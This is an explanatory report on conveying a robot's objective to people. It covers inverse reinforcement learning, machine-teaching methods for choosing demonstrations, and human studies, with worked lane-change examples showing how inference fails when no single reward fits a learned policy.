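# Explaining learned robot policies that optimise no stated objective

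## What does it mean to explain a robot by its objective?

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does. In many recent robots that rule is a neural network, and nobody can predict the robot's behaviour by reading the network's millions or billions of parameters. The people who ride in the robot, work beside it or supervise it still have to anticipate what it will do. One way to help them, called objective communication, is to convey the robot's objective, the quantity that its behaviour maximises, and let them work out the behaviour from that. This works only if the robot does maximise something, which the usual ways of training a network do not guarantee.

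*Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis on how people come to understand robots, describes a passenger whose self-driving car must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car prioritises safety far above speed will expect the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Understanding the car matters more for a safety driver, whose job is to take over when it errs. If the driver's mental model (their beliefs about how the car acts and what it can do) is wrong, they may fail to intervene in a situation the car cannot handle, or take over during a manoeuvre that is odd but safe. Someone clearing a table alongside a robot arm has a milder version of the same problem.

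People improve their mental models of a robot just by being around it, but Huang estimates that this takes hours or even days for a self-driving car, and they misjudge the car in the meantime. In a tightly organised factory, engineers can instead list what the robot does in every situation that can arise, but nobody can write such a list for city traffic.

### A lane change as a decision problem

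The usual mathematical framework for objectives is the Markov decision process (MDP), which models a sequence of choices. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds everything about the past that matters for the future.

Suppose a car in the left lane must reach the right lane before a turning, and another car is level with it on the right. The numbers in this example are invented. The state is the position and speed of both cars. The actions are to pull ahead and merge in front, or to drop back and merge behind. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, which depends partly on things the car does not control, such as the other driver. If the car pulls ahead, the other driver yields three times out of four and otherwise speeds up. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Here it is −1 for every second until the car has settled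 in the right lane, and a further −*c* for every second within two metres of the other car. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*. Discounting makes little difference over a few seconds, so γ can be 1 here.

The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, and the aim in an MDP is to maximise the expected return. A policy may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the Q-value of an action as the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards.

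In the lane change, if the other driver yields, merging in front takes 6 seconds, 2 of them close. If the other driver speeds up, the car gives way after all, and the merge takes 10 seconds, 4 of them close. Pulling ahead therefore takes 7 seconds on average, 2.5 of them close, so its Q-value is −7 − 2.5*c*. Dropping back at once takes 9 seconds, none of them close, so its Q-value is −9.

A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any starting state. With *c* = 0.4, pulling ahead is worth −8 and is optimal. With *c* = 2, it is worth −12, and dropping back is optimal. At *c* = 0.8 the two actions tie, so a single reward function can have several optimal policies. Whether a policy is optimal also depends on the reward function, so the same braking is correct for a defensive car and a mistake for an aggressive one.

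### How robots come by their policies

In reinforcement learning, engineers write down a reward function, the stated reward, and the robot learns by trial and error, without a teacher to supply the right action. It observes a state, acts, receives a reward and enters a new state. The learning algorithm uses this experience to shift the policy towards actions that brought higher returns. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network approximates the Q-values, the policy or both, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning. For the lane change, engineers might set *c* to 2, run the merge many thousands of times in a simulator, and keep the resulting network.

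Imitation learning uses no reward. A person drives, engineers record what the car observed and what the driver did, and training adjusts a network to reproduce the recorded actions as closely as possible. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs. The driver may have had some value of *c* in mind, but training never uses one.

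*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Someone who sees the car drop back, and assumes it is acting optimally, can conclude that *c* is at least 0.8. Merges with other gaps and speeds narrow the range further. The conclusion depends on the assumption of optimality, because the observer would conclude the same thing if the car had dropped back by mistake. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses tasks like driving, where people find it hard to write down exactly how they trade one thing off against another. It treats the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features. Time and closeness are two such features, and *c* is the weight of one against the other.

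A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 system, and finds that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. According to *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026), training typically raises the likelihood of the recorded actions given the images and the instruction, which is imitation learning on a large scale. Kadam and Parsa report that some newer VLAs add reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts after deployment. An instruction such as "fold the laundry" is an input to the policy rather than an objective, because it contains no score for comparing ways of folding.

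### Why people want the objective

Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in an introduction to IRL. In the lane change, for example, one number defines a whole driving style, while the network that carries it out may have millions of parameters. For Huang, it is enough for a passenger to have a feel for the trade-offs the robot makes, without being able to write the equation or score a single action.

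Transferability matters more for anticipating a robot, because the passenger needs help most in situations nobody has shown them. Suppose the car has *c* = 2, and a passenger has watched it drop back behind other cars all week. Now a parked van blocks the lane. The car can squeeze past at once, which puts it close to an oncoming car for 3 seconds, or wait 8 seconds for a clear road. A passenger who relies on a list of past behaviour ("it hangs back near other cars") expects it to wait. A passenger who understands the trade-off compares 2 × 3 = 6 for squeezing past with 8 for waiting, and correctly expects it to go, even though neither passenger has seen this manoeuvre before.

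Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. If it only copies turns, it has nothing to copy at the first intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route. Lists of examples are especially poor explanations of neural networks, because a flexible enough network can do one thing in one state and anything at all in the next. Huang concludes that each example of such a policy shows only what it does in that state.

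Research on robots that learn from other robots or from people supports the same conclusion. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function remains usable. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) recovered rewards from demonstrations and used them to train new policies after the environment had changed significantly, with much better results than earlier methods. This is indirect evidence for the human case, because a robot can spend hours computing the policy for a new reward, while a passenger has to do something similar at a glance. Huang examined whether people can do this in a driving study.

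An objective can also fit everything one has seen a robot do without being its true objective. A passenger who knows only that the car dropped back in the lane change can infer that *c* is at least 0.8, but not whether the car will pass the van, as it would for any value below about 2.7, or wait. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour depends on reward, a reward inferred under one set of transition probabilities may have the wrong optimal policies under another, even if the two sets differ only slightly. More varied evidence helps. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives conditions under which an inferred reward carries over to any transition probabilities, given at least two experts who share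 a reward and act in sufficiently different environments. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal when teaching an objective by demonstration.

### Three meanings of "not optimal"

All of this assumes that there is a true objective to convey. Huang limits the method to robots that optimise their objective perfectly, because their trade-offs must be consistent across situations. This excludes policies from imitation learning or reinforcement learning, which are "not guaranteed to behave optimally with respect to any objective function". That phrase can be read as three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

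Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. We call this the policy's feasible reward set.

The weakest claim is that the policy is not optimal for the reward it was trained on, so the stated reward lies outside the feasible set. For example, engineers might train the car with *c* = 2 and find that it pulls ahead in merges where a car with *c* = 2 would drop back. Passengers who are told the training reward will then mispredict the car. But the car may be behaving exactly as *c* = 0.5 would require, in which case objective communication still works if someone finds that value and tells passengers about it instead. The claim doesn't apply to a policy learned purely by imitation, because there is no stated reward.

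A more damaging possibility is that the policy is not optimal for any reward in the family that people consider. For the lane change, this means that no value of *c* reproduces what the car does across its merges. Gammelli and colleagues note that this can happen with a suboptimal expert, because there may be no set of weights under which the expert outperforms every other policy. A teacher then has no correct *c* to teach, even with well-chosen examples. Whether any reward in the family fits depends on the features that define it. If the car keeps its distance from lorries and crowds small cars, no single *c* may fit, but a passenger who thinks of lorries separately could find weights that do. Huang remarks, correctly as mathematics, that assuming a weighted sum of features loses no generality, since the features can be as complex as one likes. However, a passenger attends to only a handful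 of features and cannot use a reward that needs a thousand others.

In an ordinary MDP, every policy is optimal for some reward, so its feasible set is never empty, although Huang's phrase, read literally, allows even for a policy that is optimal for no reward. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, and there are less trivial ways to build a reward around a given policy. But the zero reward cannot be used to predict behaviour. Objective communication needs a reward that is in the feasible set, belongs to the family a person can grasp, and rules out enough behaviour to be worth knowing.

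The claims are easy to confuse because the stronger ones imply the weaker. A policy that fitted no reward at all would fit none in the family, and a policy that fits none in the family does not fit the stated reward either, as long as the engineers chose the stated reward from that family. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Showing that a robot falls short of its training reward does not show that no objective explains it, and proving that some reward fits does not show that a passenger could use that reward to predict anything. From here on, this report therefore always specifies whether "not optimal" means not optimal for the stated reward, for any reward in the family people consider, or for any reward at all.

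## How can a robot teach people its objective by example?

Suppose for now that the car does maximise a reward, that its engineers know the reward, and that passengers could understand it. Passengers who just ride along will still learn it slowly, because most driving reveals little about it. On an empty road, cautious and aggressive cars both stay in their lane at the speed limit. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) proposes a short training phase in which the passenger watches the car handle a few situations that an algorithm has picked because they reveal more about the reward. The idea comes from machine teaching, where the teacher uses a model of how the learner draws conclusions to find examples that lead to the right one. The paper models the passenger as doing inverse reinforcement learning with the usual roles swapped, so that the person infers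 the robot's reward.

### From a reward to a choice of examples

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, written θ·φ, where φ lists the feature values at each step and θ their weights. Adding up the discounted features along a whole trajectory ξ gives φ(ξ), so the return of the trajectory is θ·φ(ξ). In the lane change, φ(ξ) would hold the seconds taken and the seconds spent close to the other car, and θ would be (−1, −*c*). An environment *E* fixes everything except the car's own choices: the lanes, the starting position, and the path of the other car. The behaviour then follows from the weights:

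ξ(*E*, θ) = the trajectory possible in *E* that has the highest θ·φ(ξ)

This step already assumes optimality. If θ⋆ denotes the car's true weights, the passenger watches ξ(*E*, θ⋆), which an optimiser has computed from θ⋆, rather than a recording of what a trained network did.

The passenger knows which features matter and starts with a prior belief P(θ) about the weights. After watching trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, the passenger updates it by Bayes' rule:

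P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

Each likelihood P(ξ | θ) is how probable the passenger would find trajectory ξ if the car had weights θ. The aim is to choose environments that make the passenger's final belief in θ⋆ as high as possible. There are thousands of environments, too many to try every combination, so the algorithm chooses greedily. At each step it adds the environment that most raises the belief in θ⋆ given those already chosen. It stops after ten environments or when no remaining environment would raise the belief further.

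In the exact-inference model, the likelihood P(ξ | θ) is 1 if no other trajectory in that environment has a higher return under θ, and 0 otherwise. A single observation therefore rules out every θ under which the car's choice would have been suboptimal. This model again assumes optimality, this time as the passenger's belief that the car always chooses a trajectory with the highest return.

In the lane-change example, suppose the passenger considers four values of *c* equally likely, and the true one is 2. Besides the original lane change and the parked van, the algorithm can show a second lane change, in which merging behind takes 3 seconds longer than merging in front but avoids spending 2 seconds close to the other car.

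| Value of *c* | Original lane change | Second lane change | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | merge in front | merge in front | pass |
| 1 | merge behind | merge in front | pass |
| 2 (true) | merge behind | merge behind | pass |
| 4 | merge behind | merge behind | wait |

The original lane change would eliminate only 0.4 and raise the belief in *c* = 2 from a quarter to a third. The van would also raise it to a third, by eliminating 4. The second lane change eliminates both 0.4 and 1 and raises the belief to a half, so the greedy algorithm shows it first. The van then eliminates 4, and the passenger is certain that *c* = 2 without needing to see the original lane change.

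Real passengers don't compute optimal trajectories, and Huang and colleagues doubt that passengers can tell a perfect trajectory from a slightly worse one. Their approximate models therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance *d* between the trajectory the passenger saw and the trajectory that would be optimal for θ. In the deterministic version, the passenger eliminates θ only if *d* exceeds a threshold τ. In the probabilistic version, the likelihood is proportional to e^(−λ*d*), so a poor match makes θ less believable but doesn't eliminate it.

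They tried three distances. The reward distance is how much less return the observed trajectory earns under θ than the best trajectory for θ. The Euclidean distance is the average distance between the two trajectories at each moment, and models a passenger who confuses trajectories that look alike. The strategy distance is zero if both trajectories are of the same kind, such as merging in front, and infinite otherwise. Exact inference is the special case of a deterministic reward distance with τ = 0.

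With the probabilistic reward distance and λ = 1, the passenger is no longer certain after the second lane change and the van. A car with *c* = 1 would have lost only one unit of reward by merging behind, so the passenger still considers that value possible, and their belief in *c* = 2 reaches about 0.67. More examples would still help, which is why the algorithm tends to select more of them when it uses the approximate models. This depends a good deal on the values of τ and λ, which Huang and colleagues did not fit to data on people. They reasoned that a realistic learner should benefit from several examples, so they picked the values that led the algorithm to show the most.

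Only the passenger's inference is approximate; the car still acts optimally for θ⋆. Whichever distance is used, the passenger compares what the car did with what would be optimal for each θ. The probabilistic reward version has the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL, a method for learning from demonstrators who make mistakes, so it could also describe a passenger who allows for errors by the car. But it would allow only for errors that become exponentially rarer the more they reduce the reward.

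### Testing the examples on people

Huang and colleagues built a driving simulator with 21,216 environments, each with three lanes and one other car. Most are uneventful. In the rest, the car has to merge in front of or behind the other car, overtake a car ahead or stay behind it, or respond to a tailgater by changing lane or speeding up. The reward has five features, which cover closeness to the other car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from the goal. The researchers weighted these features so that the car would not be overly cautious about keeping its distance.

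The exact-inference model selected a single example. Every candidate θ had a slightly different optimal trajectory in that environment, so a perfect observer would have identified θ⋆ at once. A human would have to notice differences that may be far too small to see.

The first study recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples selected by one of the models. Then, for each of six new situations, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. The correct answer was always the optimal trajectory for θ⋆, so the study measures how well people predict an optimiser.

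People taught with the deterministic Euclidean model scored highest, and significantly higher than those taught with exact inference (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison in its favour, and most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. Showing more examples did not by itself improve performance, which was almost uncorrelated with the number of examples (r = 0.03).

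A harder comparison is with a passenger who gets no teaching and sees whatever situations come up. Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the check, watched the car in eight random environments. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of median informativeness to avoid a lucky or unlucky draw. Participants taught using the best model still scored higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

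Participants who had watched the car merge in front, but never behind, tended to conclude that it always merges in front. They did worse on situations that called for merging behind than participants who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues scored each type of situation by how many helpful examples people had seen, counting examples of only the opposite strategy as negative, and this score correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83). They then changed the algorithm so that, once no further example would raise the belief in θ⋆ by much, it adds examples of any strategy it has not yet shown.

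A follow-up study tested adding coverage with 63 people, 53 of whom passed the check. People who saw the best model's examples with coverage added did significantly better than people who saw random ones (p = 0.049), but people who saw random examples with coverage added did not (p = 0.159). The paper reports the overall effect of coverage as F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, but that F value would give a p of about 0.18. On either figure the effect is weak. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the result at p = 0.049 would not be significant after a correction.

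The choice of examples probably matters, but there is little evidence that this algorithm chooses them better than chance. The need for coverage also fits poorly with the theory that people learn by inferring the weights in the robot's objective. A passenger who was only inferring weights would understand, without seeing examples of both, that a car can merge in front when there is room and behind when there isn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly be copying what they have seen.

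### The fewest examples that pin down a reward

A passenger doesn't need to learn the exact θ⋆, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) instead aim to teach what they call the policy's behavioural equivalence class, which is the part of its feasible reward set that consists of weighted sums of known features.

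To compute it, let μ(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted feature totals from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. If *a* is the policy's action and *b* is any alternative, then *a* is optimal for weights *w* only if

*w*·(μ(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0

In the original lane change, the totals (seconds taken, seconds close) are (9, 0) for dropping back and (7, 2.5) for pulling ahead, so the difference is (2, −2.5). With *w* = (−1, −*c*), the condition becomes −2 + 2.5*c* ≥ 0, which gives the familiar bound *c* ≥ 0.8. Each such inequality restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The equivalence class is the set of weights that lie in all of these half-spaces.

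A demonstration establishes only the inequalities for the states it passes through, so it usually leaves more weights possible than the full policy would. In Brown and Niekum's example, a robot moves through a grid of six cells, one of them grey. A path from one starting cell shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A path from the top right corner, where the robot detours around the grey cell, narrows down the weights as far as the whole policy does.

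Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a small set of such demonstrations:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and the feature totals μ for every state and action.
2. Write down all the inequalities and discard those that the others already imply.
3. Run the policy from each possible starting state, and record which of the remaining inequalities each run establishes.
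4. Pick the run that establishes the most inequalities, then the run that adds the most new ones, until none is missing.

If the car with *c* = 2 faced only the three situations in the table, the inequalities would be *c* ≥ 0.8, *c* ≥ 1.5 and *c* ≤ 2.67. Since *c* ≥ 1.5 implies *c* ≥ 0.8, SCOT would show the second lane change and the van.

Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which adds demonstrations to shrink the volume of weights that remain possible. This volume is hard to estimate when there are many features, and the earlier method stopped adding demonstrations too soon. On 20 random grids with eight features, its most careful setting took almost three hours and selected 8.5 state-action pairs on average. An IRL program that learned from these pairs chose wrong actions in 18.6% of states. SCOT took about a second and selected 17.2 pairs, and a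 program that learned from those chose wrong actions in 0.7% of states.

These learners were programs, so they applied every inequality perfectly. SCOT also relies heavily on optimality, because it starts from the optimal policy and treats every action as the best available. A single mistaken action would therefore produce a false inequality. Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT's set of demonstrations is close to the best possible, but only when the demonstrations contain no errors.

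### Adapting the examples to human learners

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) adapted this approach to people using classroom techniques in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ordered demonstrations from easy to hard (scaffolding), kept the pictures simple, and made consecutive examples look alike so that the important difference stood out. The visual changes improved people's predictions. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) reports that this improvement appeared on difficult tests, and that scaffolding made no difference overall, with people doing better on difficult tests without it. The more a demonstration narrowed down the weights in theory, the less informative people found it.

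One explanation is that what people learn from an example depends on what they expected to see. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that is penalised as much for crossing mud as for making three moves. The robot first makes a two-move detour around some mud, so an observer concludes that the penalty is at least two moves, though it could still be ten. In the next layout, a detour would take four extra moves. This example is informative because the observer reasonably expects another detour. The robot instead goes straight through the mud, so the penalty must be at most four moves.

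Standard IRL misses this because it compares the robot's path with paths that deviate by one action and then return to the optimal policy. One such path avoids the mud on the way out and crosses it on the way back. No observer would expect that path, because no reward function would produce it. The 2022 method instead samples sets of weights that the person might still believe in, computes the optimal behaviour for each, and shows the demonstration that would narrow the person's beliefs the most.

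Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. The participants played three grid games that used coloured shapes to stand for things like mud, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They knew the features but not the weights, and after watching five to seven demonstrations per game they had to draw the robot's route in new layouts. On the hardest layouts, people taught with the new method were right 44% of the time, against 37% for the 2021 method. On the easiest, they were right 83% of the time, against 90%. There was no significant difference overall, and the new method took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples were too far from what people expected.

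The same study also measured how hard a situation is to predict. A situation is harder when fewer of the weights a person might believe in would lead to the correct route. People were right in 86% of the easy cases, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

These methods all fix the examples in advance, whether or not the learner keeps up. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests between the lessons. A learner who gets a test wrong sees the correct route, then an extra demonstration of the point they missed, and then more tests until they get it right. The program tracks the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of candidate weights, each with a probability. When a demonstration or an answer establishes a new inequality, the filter doesn't penalise candidates that satisfy it, but makes the others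 exponentially less likely the further they are from satisfying it. As in the probabilistic driving model, a learner can misunderstand an example and still recover.

This experiment used two grid games and had 206 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded. It measured regret, the reward lost by taking the participant's predicted route instead of the optimal one. Participants given the full set of tests and extra instruction had an average regret of 0.24, 43% lower than the 0.42 for those given preselected demonstrations (p = 0.027). The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in both groups, so the benefit did not come from extra practice. Most of the benefit came from the harder game. A third group, which got tests and corrections but no extra instruction, had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. All three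 groups rated their own understanding about equally, so asking people how well they understood would not have revealed the better method.

This is stronger evidence than the driving studies, although it comes from small games with three features. Regret also works only for a robot with a known reward, because it counts a wrong prediction as nearly right if the mistake would reduce the robot's reward only slightly.

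Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested another classroom technique in the same games, showing people a wrong route and asking them to explain and correct it. Among 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for a second test a day or so later, the technique had no significant effect on how well they predicted the robot's behaviour. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers in writing, 15 reasoned mostly about the costs of features and the trade-offs between them, as assumed in the IRL model, and two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Those who reasoned about trade-offs also tended to predict better, but the groups were so small that this is only suggestive.

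### Why not just state the reward?

If the engineers know the weights, they could tell passengers that a second spent close to another car is as bad as two seconds of delay. Sanneman and Shah compared this with a broad range of other explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Stating the reward directly worked well whether it had few features or many. But people found rewards with more features harder to understand and more work. Workload was also higher when explanations gave complete or nearly complete information. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features under one heading, such as "difficult ground" for mud, sand and gravel. Abstraction was also associated with a lower workload when there were many features.

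A stated reward also helps people who train robots. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) considers robots that learn a person's preferences. Someone who can see what such a robot has misunderstood can correct it sooner.

A passenger who knows the car's reward, however, must still work out the best action and rely on the car to take it, so predicting the car from a stated reward depends on optimality as much as predicting it from a demonstration does. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the robot's, and found in an experiment that they reflect two separate things: whether the person has the right features and weights, and whether the person's idea of the reward leads to the right behaviour. A passenger could know that *c* is 2 and still fail to see that the car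 will squeeze past the van. For this reason Lee and colleagues prefer demonstrations, citing a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

Someone also has to choose the abstractions. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate them automatically by grouping situations so as to maximise

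I(*Y*; *Z*) − β I(*X*; *Z*)

*X* stands for the feature values, *Y* for the reward and *Z* for the group that a situation belongs to. The first term measures how much information the group gives about the reward, and the second measures how much detail about the features the group keeps. A larger β gives fewer, coarser groups, which suits a busier person.

Sanneman and colleagues tested such explanations in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, more detailed groupings were associated with a higher workload, and groupings that blurred the reward more were associated with poorer knowledge of it. Less blurring was also associated with a better understanding of the behaviour that the reward leads to, but only in the navigation task. The researchers point out that the explanations in the colour task were harder to visualise.

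## What goes wrong when no single objective fits the robot's behaviour?

Every teaching method described so far assumes that the robot acts optimally. Huang excludes learned policies because their trade-offs may not be "consistent across situations", and a passenger who learns a trade-off from a few situations needs it to hold in others. Huang did not test how a robot with inconsistent trade-offs affects people.

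### Two merges that contradict each other

Suppose training has left a car with an odd habit. When it merges, it can go ahead of the other car or fall in behind. Falling in behind scores zero, and going ahead scores

*a* × (seconds saved) − *b* × (closeness)

where closeness is the number of seconds within two metres of the other car. The ratio *b*/*a* plays the part that *c* played in the earlier lane change, and the numbers are again invented. In merge A, going ahead saves 4 seconds at a closeness of 2. In merge B, it saves 6 seconds at a closeness of 1. The car always goes ahead in A and always falls in behind in B.

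Going ahead saves more time and involves less closeness in B than in A, so anyone who would go ahead in A should also go ahead in B. Going ahead in A is optimal only if 4*a* − 2*b* ≥ 0, so *b* is at most 2*a*. Falling in behind in B is optimal only if 6*a* − *b* ≤ 0, so *b* is at least 6*a*. If *a* is not negative, both conditions hold only when *a* and *b* are zero, and we can't use a zero reward to predict what the robot will do.

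Negative weights, such as *a* = −1 and *b* = −4, make both choices optimal, but they penalise saving time and reward crowding other cars. So the car is optimal for some reward, but not for any useful reward in the family people consider. Adding a feature, such as one for lorries, might give the family a useful reward that fits, but if each exception needs its own feature, the reward becomes the list of cases it was meant to replace.

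With *a* fixed at 1, the table shows how much reward the car gives up under different values of *b*.

| Value of *b* | Optimal in A | Optimal in B | Given up in A | Given up in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ahead | ahead | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | tie | ahead | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | behind | ahead | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | behind | behind | 10 | 0 |

A passenger who uses exact inference eliminates every *b* above 2 after merge A and every *b* below 6 after merge B. No value of *b* remains, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

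A passenger who has seen only one of the merges is arguably worse off, because nothing seems wrong. A passenger who has seen only A thinks the car is aggressive and expects it to go ahead in B. One who has seen only B thinks it is very cautious and expects it to fall in behind in A. Each conclusion fits what the passenger has seen but leads to a wrong prediction, so a short, well-chosen set of examples could leave people confidently mistaken.

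### What a forgiving observer concludes

Real passengers allow for mistakes. The usual model of this is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(score/*T*). The noise scale *T* is small for a nearly perfect driver and large for an erratic one. With two options, the chance of going ahead is 1/(1 + e^(−score/*T*)).

If *a* and *T* are both 1, the passenger finds that the two observed choices are most probable when *b* is about 1.98. Raising *b* makes the choice in B more probable, but it counts twice as much against the choice in A, where the closeness is twice as great. These effects balance when the passenger gives the car a 51% chance of going ahead in A and a chance of under 2% of falling in behind in B, though the car always makes these choices. Huang's probabilistic reward model, which scores each *b* by the reward the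 car gives up, produces almost the same value, *b* = 2.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If the passenger watches each merge a hundred times, the best value of *b* is still 1.98, and the passenger only becomes surer of it. Bayesian updating compares the candidates with one another, so it favours the least bad candidate even if that candidate fits the behaviour very badly.

The passenger could instead fit the noise level *T* along with the weights. At *b* = 1.98 and *T* = 1, the probability of seeing both choices is about 0.9%. As *T* grows, each choice approaches a coin toss and the probability of seeing both rises towards 25%. No pair of non-negative weights raises it above 25% at any noise level. The best fit therefore describes the car as acting at random, although its behaviour is perfectly regular.

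This outcome at least signals that something is wrong, and researchers have used it that way in the reverse case, where a robot infers a person's objective. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm infer both the objective and the noise level. The arm's candidate objectives traded off efficiency, keeping a cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When a demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the arm identified the right objective, with high confidence if the demonstration was perfect and somewhat less if a person had given it by hand. When a demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which no candidate covered, the arm assigned almost equal probability to all the objectives, at the highest noise levels. A robot that detects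 this can stop and ask what the person meant, or disregard the input.

Bobu and colleagues also point out that the signal fails when a person wants something outside the robot's candidate objectives but behaves in a way that one candidate explains fairly well. The robot then treats a missing objective as slight noise. This is more likely with a larger set of candidates, and only a lot of varied input reveals that no single candidate explains everything. Passengers who see five or ten examples would struggle to notice this.

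They also cannot always tell an unusual objective from a mistake. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer from behaviour alone both a demonstrator's reward and how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The car would behave the same way in the two merges if it optimised the perverse reward with negative weights, if it had sensible weights with *b* = 1 and erred in B, or if it had *b* = 7 and erred in A.

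### When passengers overlook a feature

Huang's thesis includes simulations of a related problem, in which the car perfectly optimises five features but the passengers consider only four, ignoring either acceleration or turning. The passengers can learn at most the right trade-off among those four features, so Huang scored them by the probability they gave to the weights that represent it.

Much of the car's driving looks suboptimal when judged by those weights. In half of the situations used as teaching examples, the car's trajectory differed from the one the four-feature reward would have produced. Even the strategy differed, such as merging ahead instead of behind, in 21% of them for passengers who ignored acceleration and 14% for those who ignored turning. A passenger who uses exact inference permanently rules out the right answer after one such example, and almost no sequence of examples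 taught these passengers anything useful.

Examples chosen for a learner who tolerates small physical differences between trajectories were slightly more robust than the others. These examples were the most effective set for passengers who ignored acceleration, as they had been for real people. Huang suggests that the human participants may also have overlooked acceleration, since they watched a video and could not feel the car brake. Passengers who considered an extra feature that the car ignored learned as well as before. However, Huang counted it as a success if the weights had the right trade-offs among the car's own features, and acknowledges that this may be too generous in practice.

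Passengers can be too forgiving of oddities in the car's driving to learn much from it. When Huang made the simulated passengers twice as tolerant as the teaching algorithm assumed, they learned almost nothing from any set of examples, because too many weights remained plausible.

The simulated car has an objective, so its engineers could fix the problem by telling passengers about the missing feature, but the two-merge car may have no such feature to describe.

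People may also use remembered examples, as well as inferred weights, to predict what the robot will do. Huang compared several models with the confidence ratings that participants gave in the driving studies. Models in which people only infer an objective had correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 with the ratings, and a model in which people only compare a new situation with remembered examples had a correlation of 0.40. Combining the two gave correlations of 0.40 to 0.61. Someone who remembers merge B might therefore expect the car to fall in behind there again. But the combined model treats a trajectory as likely only if both the inferred objective and the remembered examples support it, so memory would not outweigh a trade-off that rules the trajectory out. Memory is also of little use in unfamiliar situations, which are the reason for teaching an objective.

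### How wrong can the inferred reward be?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied the general problem of how far an inferred reward will be from the true one when the observer's behaviour model is wrong. A behaviour model is an assumption about how rewards turn into actions.

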